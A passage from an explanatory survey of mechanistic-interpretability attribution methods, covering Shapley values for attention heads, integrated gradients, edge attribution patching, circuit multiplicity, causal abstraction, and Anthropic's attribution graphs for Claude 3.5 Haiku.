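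If we treat the circuit and the other heads as two players, their interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 ≈ −2.5, and each player's Shapley value is its own effect plus half the interaction. This gives about 3.5 for the circuit and 0.2 for the other heads. The other heads' value is small because they help by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but hurt by about 1.1 when it is missing.

The same arithmetic extends to any number of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the joint effect of a set of heads as the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on. A head's Shapley value is its own effect, plus half of the interaction term for each pair it belongs to, a third of the term for each triple, and so on up to all 144 heads.

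*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) stops this sum after the pairs, which makes it practical to compute, but the shares may no longer add up to the correct total. In the alarm that needs two of three detectors, no detector has an effect of its own, each pair has an interaction of 1, and the triple has an interaction of −2. Stopping after the pairs gives each detector ½ + ½ = 1, for a total of 3 instead of 1. Including the triple's term would lower each share by ⅔ to the correct ⅓.

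### Games with a different payoff

That paper records which token each attention head in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama attends to most at each position in 500 maths problems. The payoff is the entropy of these records, a measure of how varied they are. This payoff also doesn't take the model's answers into account, so a head whose attention varies a lot can get a high Shapley value even if later layers don't use its output. The paper proposes removing the heads with the lowest values.

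*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) trains a separate classifier on measurements of attention heads, then computes SHAP values for the heads as inputs to that classifier. These values explain the classifier's predictions, not the language model's. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies Shapley values to neurons. Switching off the neurons outside the coalition can give credit to backup neurons, as it can with attention heads.

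Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and uses a maximum-flow algorithm to find how much could flow through the network. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that the flow out of each token is its Shapley value if all the players are in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. The result doesn't hold for players from different layers, because the same flow would be counted once in each layer. They also proved that raw attention weights and the effects of removing one component at a time can't be Shapley values of any game, except in degenerate cases.

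The proof works because the algorithm runs only once, on the whole network. Removing a token then subtracts exactly its own flow, because the flow can't take another route. Each token's contribution is the same in every order, so averaging over orders changes nothing. Suppose two tokens could each carry one unit, but a later bottleneck lets only one unit through. The algorithm may send everything through the first token, everything through the second, or half through each. All three are maximum flows, and each gives different "Shapley values". If the algorithm ran again for every coalition, either token alone could carry the full unit, as in the OR alarm, and each token would get ½.

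*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to models that generate text word by word. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) also uses maximum flow to attribute importance to tokens. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow reflects a model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. Total flow also leaves out the MLP layers and the content that the heads move.

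Eggen and colleagues use a payoff closer to the output. They set negative gradients to zero and multiply each attention weight by its gradient. In the simplest version, a coalition's payoff is the sum of its tokens' scores, so each token's Shapley value is its own score.

### Splitting one head among its queries, keys and values

*Circuit Fingerprints* computes Shapley values exactly by limiting the game to a few players, the query, key and value inputs of a single attention head. To define the payoff, the method first runs the model on each of two competing answers alone, such as "Paris" and "Rome". The difference between their final vectors gives a direction in the residual stream that separates the two answers. A component's score S is how far its output moves along this direction between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. The scores of all components add up to how far the whole stream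 moves along it.

The method then runs each head with mixtures of inputs. S_QK, for example, is the head's score when its queries and keys come from the clean prompt and its values from the corrupted one. There are eight such mixtures, and the share of the queries is

φ_Q = ⅓ [S_Q − S_∅] + ⅙ [S_QK − S_K] + ⅙ [S_QV − S_V] + ⅓ [S_QKV − S_KV]

The formulas for keys and values have the same form. The three shares add up to S_QKV − S_∅, the full change in the head's score.

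In a made-up example, clean values alone give a score of 0.2, because the head spreads its attention and copies a little of the right name. Adding clean queries raises the score to 0.6, and then adding clean keys raises it to 1. If clean keys are added to clean values without clean queries, the score stays at 0.2. Without clean values, the score is always 0.

| Input | Effect of inserting its clean version | Effect of restoring its corrupted version | Shapley value |
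|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Keys | 0 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Values | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1 (before rounding) |

For the task of choosing the right name in GPT-2 small, *Circuit Fingerprints* reports that queries account for most of the name movers' scores and keys for most of the S-inhibition heads' scores. The first result agrees with path patching experiments, in which the S-inhibition heads influence the name movers through the name movers' queries. The second fits less well, because in those experiments the signal about the repeated name enters the S-inhibition heads through their *values*. The choice of payoff may explain the mismatch, because an S-inhibition head mainly influences later heads, while the payoff measures only how far its output points towards one name or the other.

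To score the edge from an earlier component i to head j, the method combines the three shares:

E(i → j) = S_j · (φ_Q · R_Q + φ_K · R_K + φ_V · R_V)

R_Q is the fraction of the relevant signal in the head's query input that comes from component i, and R_K and R_V are the corresponding fractions for keys and values. Each of the three sums to 1 over all earlier components, so the scores of the edges into a head add up to the head's score if the three Shapley values are first scaled to sum to 1. But the published algorithm, which works backwards from the output, multiplies by the later component's importance a second time when it passes credit to earlier components, so as written it does not conserve credit from layer to layer. It also leaves out layer normalisation and indirect effects from earlier token positions.

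*Circuit Fingerprints* tests the resulting circuits with the circuit-model distance (CMD), a metric from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. CMD measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. The tests cover three tasks (choosing the right name, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions) in four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. GPT-2 small can't do the multiple-choice task, which leaves 11 combinations of model and task. The average CMD over these was 0.061 for *Circuit Fingerprints*, compared with 0.046 for EAP and 0.030 for EAP-IG, which are both gradient methods. These scores are for the whole method, so we can't tell from them whether Shapley weights work better than equal weights for queries, keys and values.

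The paper also tested whether its direction affects the model's behaviour. Pushing the heads' activations along that direction lowered the probability of the right name to 0.014 and the logit difference to −4.07. Patching in corrupted activations lowered them to 0 and −7.34, so the direction captures much, but not all, of what patching changes.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

Gradients offer a way to average over orders without testing coalitions. Split each input's change into many small steps, treat every step as a separate player, and let the players arrive in random order. At any moment, about the same fraction of every input's change has arrived, so the inputs move along the straight line from background to foreground. With infinitely many steps, the credit of each input becomes the Aumann–Shapley value, known in machine learning as integrated gradients:

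IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

Here x is the foreground and x′ the background. These credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), because their sum is the integral of the output's rate of change along the line.

Integrated gradients attributions need not equal ordinary Shapley values. For Y = X1·X2, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, both methods give ½ to each input. For Y = X1·X2², the Shapley values are still ½ each, since neither input changes the output without the other, but integrated gradients gives ⅓ to X1 and ⅔ to X2. The results differ because ordinary Shapley values use only the outputs with each input at 0 or 1, while integrated gradients depends on how the output changes between those settings.

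In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few points. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) writes it as an average over m equal steps that includes the end point but not the starting point. For Y = X1·X2, five steps give each input 0.6, so the total is 1.2 instead of 1. The error shrinks as the number of steps grows.

Conductance, which Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), extends this idea to internal neurons. While the input moves along the line, a neuron's value h changes, and its conductance is

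∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (dh/dt) dt

By the chain rule, the conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the total change in output if everything from the input passes through that layer. The 12 attention heads in one layer of GPT-2 small don't meet this condition, because the residual stream bypasses them. Their conductances add up to the total change only if the stream's conductance is included.

In the earlier example with a copying layer and a squaring layer, the output rises by 6. Applied to edges, conductance gives 2 to each of the two routes into the squaring layer and 1 to each of the other two routes. Averaging over orders gives the same shares. Conductance needs no coalitions, but it requires a network whose output changes smoothly. *Shapley Flow* rejects such methods because causal graphs of people's features often contain categories and models without gradients, such as decision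 trees. These obstacles don't arise with a transformer's internal activations.

### Edge scores that only rank

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate what patching each edge would do. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give its score for an edge from u to v as

(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the measure with respect to the input of v)

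The method takes the gradient in the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge at a given position. The estimate is exact if everything after the edge is linear, and can be badly wrong otherwise.

EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean runs. It does not generally have the conservation property of integrated gradients. When the path runs between the two *inputs*, EAP-IG multiplies the total change in u's output by an unweighted average of the gradient, whereas conductance weights each gradient by how fast u's output is changing at that point. The two methods agree if u's output changes at a constant rate along the path.

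The difference shows up even in a chain with one edge into the output. Let h = x² and Y = h², and let x go from 0 to 1. Y then increases by 1, entirely through h, and both conductance and exact patching give the edge from h to Y an effect of 1. EAP-IG gives it ⅔, even with infinitely many steps. EAP predicts that corrupting the edge would lower the output by 2.

| Method | What it scores | Do the scores add up? |
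|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Any set of players | Yes, to the change in the payoff |
| Shapley Flow | Edges | Yes, across every full cut |
| Integrated gradients | Inputs | Yes, with enough steps |
| Conductance | Neurons | Yes, across every full cut, with enough steps |
| *Circuit Fingerprints* | Queries, keys and values of one head | Yes, to the change in that head's score |
| Attention flow | Tokens in one layer | Yes, to the total flow |
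| Activation patching | Components | Not in general |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Edges | Not in general, but yes across a full cut of a linear network |

Scores that don't sum to the total change in output can be good enough for finding a circuit, because the usual procedure uses only their order. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes it, the procedure sorts the edges by score and takes the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reaches a target faithfulness, often 80%.

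Some output measures also make it impossible to divide the answer's score among edges. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) uses EAP-IG with a divergence between the model's clean and altered predictions. A divergence is smallest when the two predictions match, so its gradient in the clean run is zero and plain EAP would score every edge as 0. EAP-IG avoids this by averaging gradients over other points, but its scores then measure how far the predictions move, regardless of which answer becomes more likely.

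A high rank doesn't guarantee that the model needs a component, either. Park and colleagues looked for attention heads that appeared in a model's circuit only after training on worked reasoning. Disabling a handful of them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a 2024 maths competition from 30.0% to 26.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same procedure raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to one and four problems, respectively.

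Adding an edge's scores across token positions can also distort its ranking. If an edge scores +100 at one token and −100 at another, its total is 0, although it matters at both. Haklay and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on a task of choosing the right name. They ranked edges once by adding signed scores across positions within each prompt and once by adding absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used one method on different samples of prompts. Absolute values prevent cancellation, but they no longer divide the change in output. Keeping positions separate prevents cancellation across positions and preserves that division. On a task about completing a span of years, circuits with separate positions were about as faithful as circuits without them, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

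### Comparisons with exact patching

MIB tests whether such rankings find good circuits. Its circuit track has 12 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. For each ranking, it keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100% of the components, replaces the others' activations with corrupted ones, and measures faithfulness by the logit difference. The main score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept.

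Arora and colleagues introduced MAttr, a method that learns a ranking directly. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, partly corrupts the components ranked too low to fit, and adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. In September 2026, it led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, and the next entry had 1.95. After one training step, its expected scores match integrated gradients with the average subtracted, which keeps the order but makes the scores add up to zero.

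Circuits that reproduced the full model exactly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. Higher scores come from circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for instance because they omit heads that reduce the preference for that answer. A CPR of 5.6 therefore doesn't mean that the circuits match the model well. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw, and also that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits. A random ranking scores about 0.25 merely because the largest circuit contains the whole model.

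Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, ran a broader test on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with five tasks each. They measured how much performance remains when only the circuit is kept intact, how much is lost when the circuit is corrupted, and how much of that loss is specific to the task. Higher scores are better, and the scoring gives more weight to small circuits and no credit for outperforming the full model. All the methods rank heads by signed scores.

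| Method | Keeping only the circuit | Corrupting the circuit | Damage specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Exact patching beat both gradient approximations on all three measures. EAP-IG also did worse than EAP, the opposite of the result in *Circuit Fingerprints*. *Circuit Fingerprints* scored edges instead of heads and used a metric dominated by large circuits, so both results can be right. On Qwen3, EAP-IG's top-ranked heads overlapped more across tasks than those from exact patching, which suggests that EAP-IG partly picks out heads that the model uses whatever the task.

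JuntaLearner, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, corrupts whole sets of heads, learns which sets have the largest effects, and shrinks the sets as training goes on. Its lead of 0.01 over exact patching is too small to mean much, especially since the researchers chose its settings for each model by its scores on these same tasks. Starting JuntaLearner with large sets gave better predicted scores on all three models than training it on single heads throughout, which is better evidence that combinations matter.

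The method is related to the Shapley value because it tests heads in combination with others, but its scores don't divide the output among the heads. A sampling version, which the researchers used for smaller models, compares sets that contain a head with sets of the same size that don't. Suppose head A produces the whole effect and head B contributes nothing. With sets of one head, A's set has an effect of 1 and B's has an effect of 0, so B gets 0 − 1 = −1. The Shapley value would give B 0. The researchers note that a head with no causal role may get a nonzero score, and they use only the ranking.

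On MIB, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat exact patching on all three measures. MAttr's faithfulness rose earlier as circuits grew, but its circuits overshot the full model by so much that its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

Exact patching is practical for small models. It took seconds to minutes on GPT-2 small and Qwen3, where JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower. On Llama 3.1 8B, exact patching took 97 minutes on the slowest task, while JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes. Neither *Matryoshka attribution* nor *Slaying the Hydra* included sampled Shapley values for all components, so it remains unclear whether averaging over orders would find better circuits than patching one head at a time.

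## A small network for exclusive-or: many internal graphs that fit

Computing the scores in the last section requires someone to choose the nodes of the network's graph first. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how much freedom there is in that choice. They trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit.

The task was exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute it in several ways, including:

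- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers could read every weight, so the only open questions were which formula the network used and which neurons computed it.

### Circuits, gates and mappings

The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning subgraphs that still computed XOR without error when the rest of the network was deleted. They tried every subgraph and found 85. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, counting activations above some threshold as 1 and the rest as 0. A labelling was valid if every neuron's label always followed from the labels of the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid labellings, an average of about 536 each.

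Méloux and colleagues also started from a formula and looked for neurons that behave like its variables. They tested candidate neurons by activation patching, comparing the network's output with what the formula predicts. Suppose some neurons are meant to hold Q = A AND B from the first formula. We run the network on (1, 1), where Q is 1, and insert those neurons' activations into a run on (1, 0). Changing Q to 1 in the formula changes its output from 1 to 0, so the network's output should change too. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the network and the formula agree after such a swap. They tried two formulas and found 159 mappings between variables and neurons with a perfect score, with some for each formula.

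A second XOR network had 59 working circuits and 114,230 labellings. The researchers list all 24 labellings of one circuit, which show how a single circuit can have so many. One neuron's activation falls as more inputs are turned on. A threshold of −0.003 makes it a "not both" gate, and a threshold of 0.321 makes it a "neither" gate. Another neuron in the same layer can be read in the same two ways. In half of the labellings the first neuron is "not both" and the second is "neither", and in the other half they swap roles.

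The counts overstate the disagreement, though. Each of these neurons distinguishes three cases (no inputs on, one or two), so a yes-or-no label has to group two of them together. Many labellings also differ only in a gate's output for combinations of values it never receives. Across the four possible inputs, the 24 labellings give the neurons only six distinct sets of values, so the explanation still isn't unique.

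Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks in which the search found nothing. The numbers fell when a network was trained on up to four gates at once, probably because it had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

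Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. They compare having several circuits to having the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but lead to the same predictions. Any circuit that passes is good enough to predict the network's normal output. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting its circuit needs to know whether another circuit could still produce it.

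### Repeated searches in language models

Researchers can't check every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used the search method ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy the token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control.

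Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. But connections selected for only one band also helped with the others. The connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In these transformers, the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

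So at least some of the variety comes from the search, since a small change in the prompts can decide which of two redundant connections ACDC keeps. Testing can hide this, because many studies test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

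In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit in GPT-2 for the task of choosing the right name, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections found in either. When the researchers set all other connections to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one in every test prompt.

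The researchers argue that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike a main head and its backup. Their test doesn't establish this, because a model with over 95% of its connections at zero isn't operating normally. Also, when they removed only the first circuit, the model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, but its accuracy was 46.2%, about what guessing between two names would give. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model's connections are at zero.

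*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports more serious disagreement between circuits. It varied defensible research choices, including the type of patching, the output measure, the size threshold and the prompts. The resulting circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size (an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42), but their functions agreed hardly more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.01, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement). This need not contradict the copying study, which kept the search method fixed and varied only the tokens and the repeated runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a search whose result is guaranteed to stay the same when the set of examples changes slightly.

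### Arrows that can be false and nodes that someone has to choose

In Shapley Flow, the analyst chooses the arrows between input features. An arrow such as the one from race to serum magnesium is a claim about the world, and it can be false. Inside a network, the arrows are known, and the analyst instead chooses which numbers to treat as one node. Two analysts can choose differently and both be right, although their results may differ, as they did when we grouped features under a common parent. However, a claim that the model *relies* on a particular circuit can still be false.

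The coarsest choice is to treat a layer's complete state as one node. Let h(x) be that state and g the rest of the network, so that Y = g(h(x)). If everything from the input passes through this layer, then

Natural indirect effect = g(h(1)) − g(h(0)) = total effect

The direct effect and the interaction are both zero. This is true of every such layer, even in a network with random weights, so the result locates nothing. (In a transformer, the complete state includes the residual stream at every token.)

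Splitting the state into parts makes the effects informative, but it also brings back interactions and redundancy. For example, an XOR network with two hidden neurons, R = A AND NOT B and S = B AND NOT A, outputs 1 if R + S is at least 1. When the input (A, B) changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), R falls from 1 to 0, S rises from 0 to 1, and the output stays at 1.

| Nodes | Effect of inserting each new value | Interaction | Total effect |
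|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 0 | none | 0 |
| The neurons R and S | −1 and 0 | +1 | 0 |
| The directions R + S and S − R | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inserting only R's new value leaves both neurons off, so the output falls to 0. Inserting only S's new value turns both neurons on, which no real input does, and the output stays at 1 because S is redundant while R is on. The directions separate how many neurons are on from which one is on, while the neurons mix the two. Only which one is on changes, and the output doesn't depend on that.

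All three rows are correct. The third describes this change most simply, but it uses directions that someone has to find, while the first two need only parts the network already has.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction defines when such a re-description is legitimate. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions have matching effects. The translation often starts with an *alignment map*, an invertible function that describes a layer in new coordinates. The experimenter replaces one coordinate with its value from another run, converts the result back into neuron activations, and lets the network continue. In the example above, R + S and S − R are the neuron axes rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. Distributed alignment search learns a suitable rotation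 by training it to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

A translation can match perfectly without being unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignments can connect the same network and algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

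*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves the much stronger result that nearly any network that solves a task matches *any* algorithm for it, if the alignment map can be any invertible function. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different states in every layer, that each possible output can be reached from some state of every layer, and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.

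The proof uses the fact that each state then identifies its input. A sufficiently flexible map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from the state. After the swap, it can convert the mixture into any state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map does, much like a lookup table.

This also happened in practice when the researchers tried to match language models to an algorithm for choosing the right name. The algorithm's single variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, even models with random weights reached an IIA of nearly 100%. With a linear map, the score rose as the model trained, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The nonlinear map failed when the test prompts used names that weren't in the map's training data.

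Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network *implements* every algorithm that some map can match to it. But they argue that few of these algorithms explain much, because a good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child does this by judging each pair "same" or "different" and comparing the judgments, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. Geiger and colleagues see some reason to prefer linear maps, since later parts of a system can easily read linear information, but they expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the system and task.

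Their reply handles the random models well, since those models failed on new names. But neither a linear map nor a standard test on unseen prompts is always enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. No competent English model works this way, but the interventions had strong effects on unseen test sentences.

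A made-up example shows how this can happen. Let g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let n represent grammatical number, so that the model continues with "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. We can describe the same state with the coordinates p = g + n/2 and q = g, which makes p −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". If we insert the woman's p into the man's run and leave q alone, g stays at −1. Then 0.5 = −1 + n/2, so n = 3 and the verb becomes plural. The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but changing p while holding q fixed turns the difference in gender into a change in number.

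The same thing can happen with a plausible hypothesis, unlike the idea that gender controls verb number. The researchers also looked for a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Inserting its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a linear map, they found two dimensions that produced such changes. But deleting those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because other components may have compensated for the loss, as backup heads do. The result still shows why researchers should run a removal test even when an insertion succeeds.

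### Which nodes to use

Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing mediators according to the purpose of the study. Heads, neurons or whole layers may be enough to find roughly where something happens, for example before editing a model. Researchers can test these one by one without a prior theory. Whole layers are useful mainly as a starting point, since each layer carries many kinds of information. Single neurons are more precise, but many respond to several unrelated things.

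The survey suggests testing a specific hypothesis about how the model works by using an alignment search to look for subspaces (groups of directions). The search can find a variable spread over many neurons, but the researcher has to guess the algorithm first. The parasite features show that the search can seem to confirm a wrong guess.

Mueller and colleagues recommend learned directions for explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis. These directions can come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They are often easier to interpret than neurons, and attribution graphs use similar learned features to build a substitute for the model. But the autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly, and a person or another model still has to label the directions.

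Finer nodes can make a circuit more specific to its task but less consistent across examples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but circuits for different tasks overlapped so much that damaging one hurt other tasks as much as its own. Damaging a circuit made of neurons hurt its own task far more than others, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Circuits of learned features in the model Gemma-2-2B behaved much like the neuron circuits.

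## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku: paths through a substitute model

The circuits in the earlier sections are parts of the network itself. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic instead replaced part of the network with learned features and traced paths through this substitute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. For each prompt, the method produces an *attribution graph*, in which the contributions to every node add up exactly.

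### Replacing the MLP layers

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that MLP layers make it hard to trace a feature from one layer to the next, because an interpretable feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They used a *transcoder*, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. A transcoder can take the layer's place because it imitates the layer's calculation, rather than rewriting its activations as a sparse autoencoder does.

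Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer* transcoder. A feature in layer ℓ reads the residual stream x_ℓ at that layer, and its activation is

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc x_ℓ)

JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs 0. The feature can then write to the output of its own MLP layer and of every later one. The substitute for the MLP output in layer ℓ is the sum of what all the features up to that layer write to it:

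ŷ_ℓ = Σ over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k → ℓ) · a_k

Training reduces the squared error of these sums and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and an error of 11.5%.

### Freezing everything else for one prompt

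Simply replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a poor copy of the model. In the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But Haiku's transcoder has almost twice the reconstruction error, so there is no reason to expect a better match for Haiku.

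The researchers therefore build a separate *local replacement model* for each prompt, with three further changes:

- Every attention head keeps the attention pattern it had when the original model read the prompt.
- Every normalisation step keeps the scale factor it had in that run.
- An error node at each token and layer adds the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version.

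This model is guaranteed to reproduce the original's activations and output exactly, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses. Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce an exact match, with the error nodes supplying everything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the two models behave identically only on the given input.

### From Dallas to Austin

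Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or could first infer that the state is Texas.

The graph for this prompt has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features by reading texts that activate them, then grouped similar ones by hand into "supernodes". The main paths to the answer run

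- from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin"
- from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin"

"Texas" and "say a capital" also raise the score of "Austin" directly, and some paths run from "Dallas" to "Austin" features without passing through "Texas". So according to the graph, two-step recall and a memorised association both contribute.

The researchers then tested these paths in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model's answer was no longer a capital.

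In the most informative test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find the features for California. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on the shortcut from "Dallas", changing the state features should have made no difference.

This is activation patching with a group of features as the mediator, but it doesn't measure a natural indirect effect, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention instead of giving the features the exact values they have in the Oakland prompt. To change an answer, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, or activate new ones far more strongly than usual. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps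 working when they are switched off. The test therefore shows that the state features *can* control the answer, but not how much of Haiku's usual preference for "Austin" passes through them.

The method also guarantees part of the agreement between the graph and the intervention results. The interventions hold the MLP outputs at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues rightly treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

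For the addition problem 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit and giving the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but reading it this simply didn't reliably predict the new digit.

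### Why the contributions add up

The edge from a source node s to a target t has the value

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the source's activation. The weight w(s → t) adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, without passing through another feature. With attention and normalisation frozen, these routes are linear, so

h_t = Σ over all sources s of A(s → t)

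(*Circuit Tracing* omits a_s from this sum but includes it in the definition of an edge.) For a feature, h_t is the *preactivation*, the number JumpReLU compares with the threshold. For an output token, h_t is the logit.

We can follow the addition through the Dallas graph with made-up numbers. Let the tokens "Dallas" and "capital" and one error node each have the value 1, and let

- Texas = 0.8 · Dallas + 0.2 · error = 1
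- say a capital = capital = 1
- say Austin = 2 · Texas + say a capital = 3
- logit of "Austin" = say Austin + Texas + say a capital + 0.5 · Dallas = 5.5

Multiplying the weights along each path gives its contribution to the logit:

| Path to the logit of "Austin" | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas → say Austin | 1.6 |
| Dallas → Texas | 0.8 |
| Dallas, directly | 0.5 |
| capital → say a capital → say Austin | 1.0 |
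| capital → say a capital | 1.0 |
| error → Texas → say Austin | 0.4 |
| error → Texas | 0.2 |
| Total | 5.5 |

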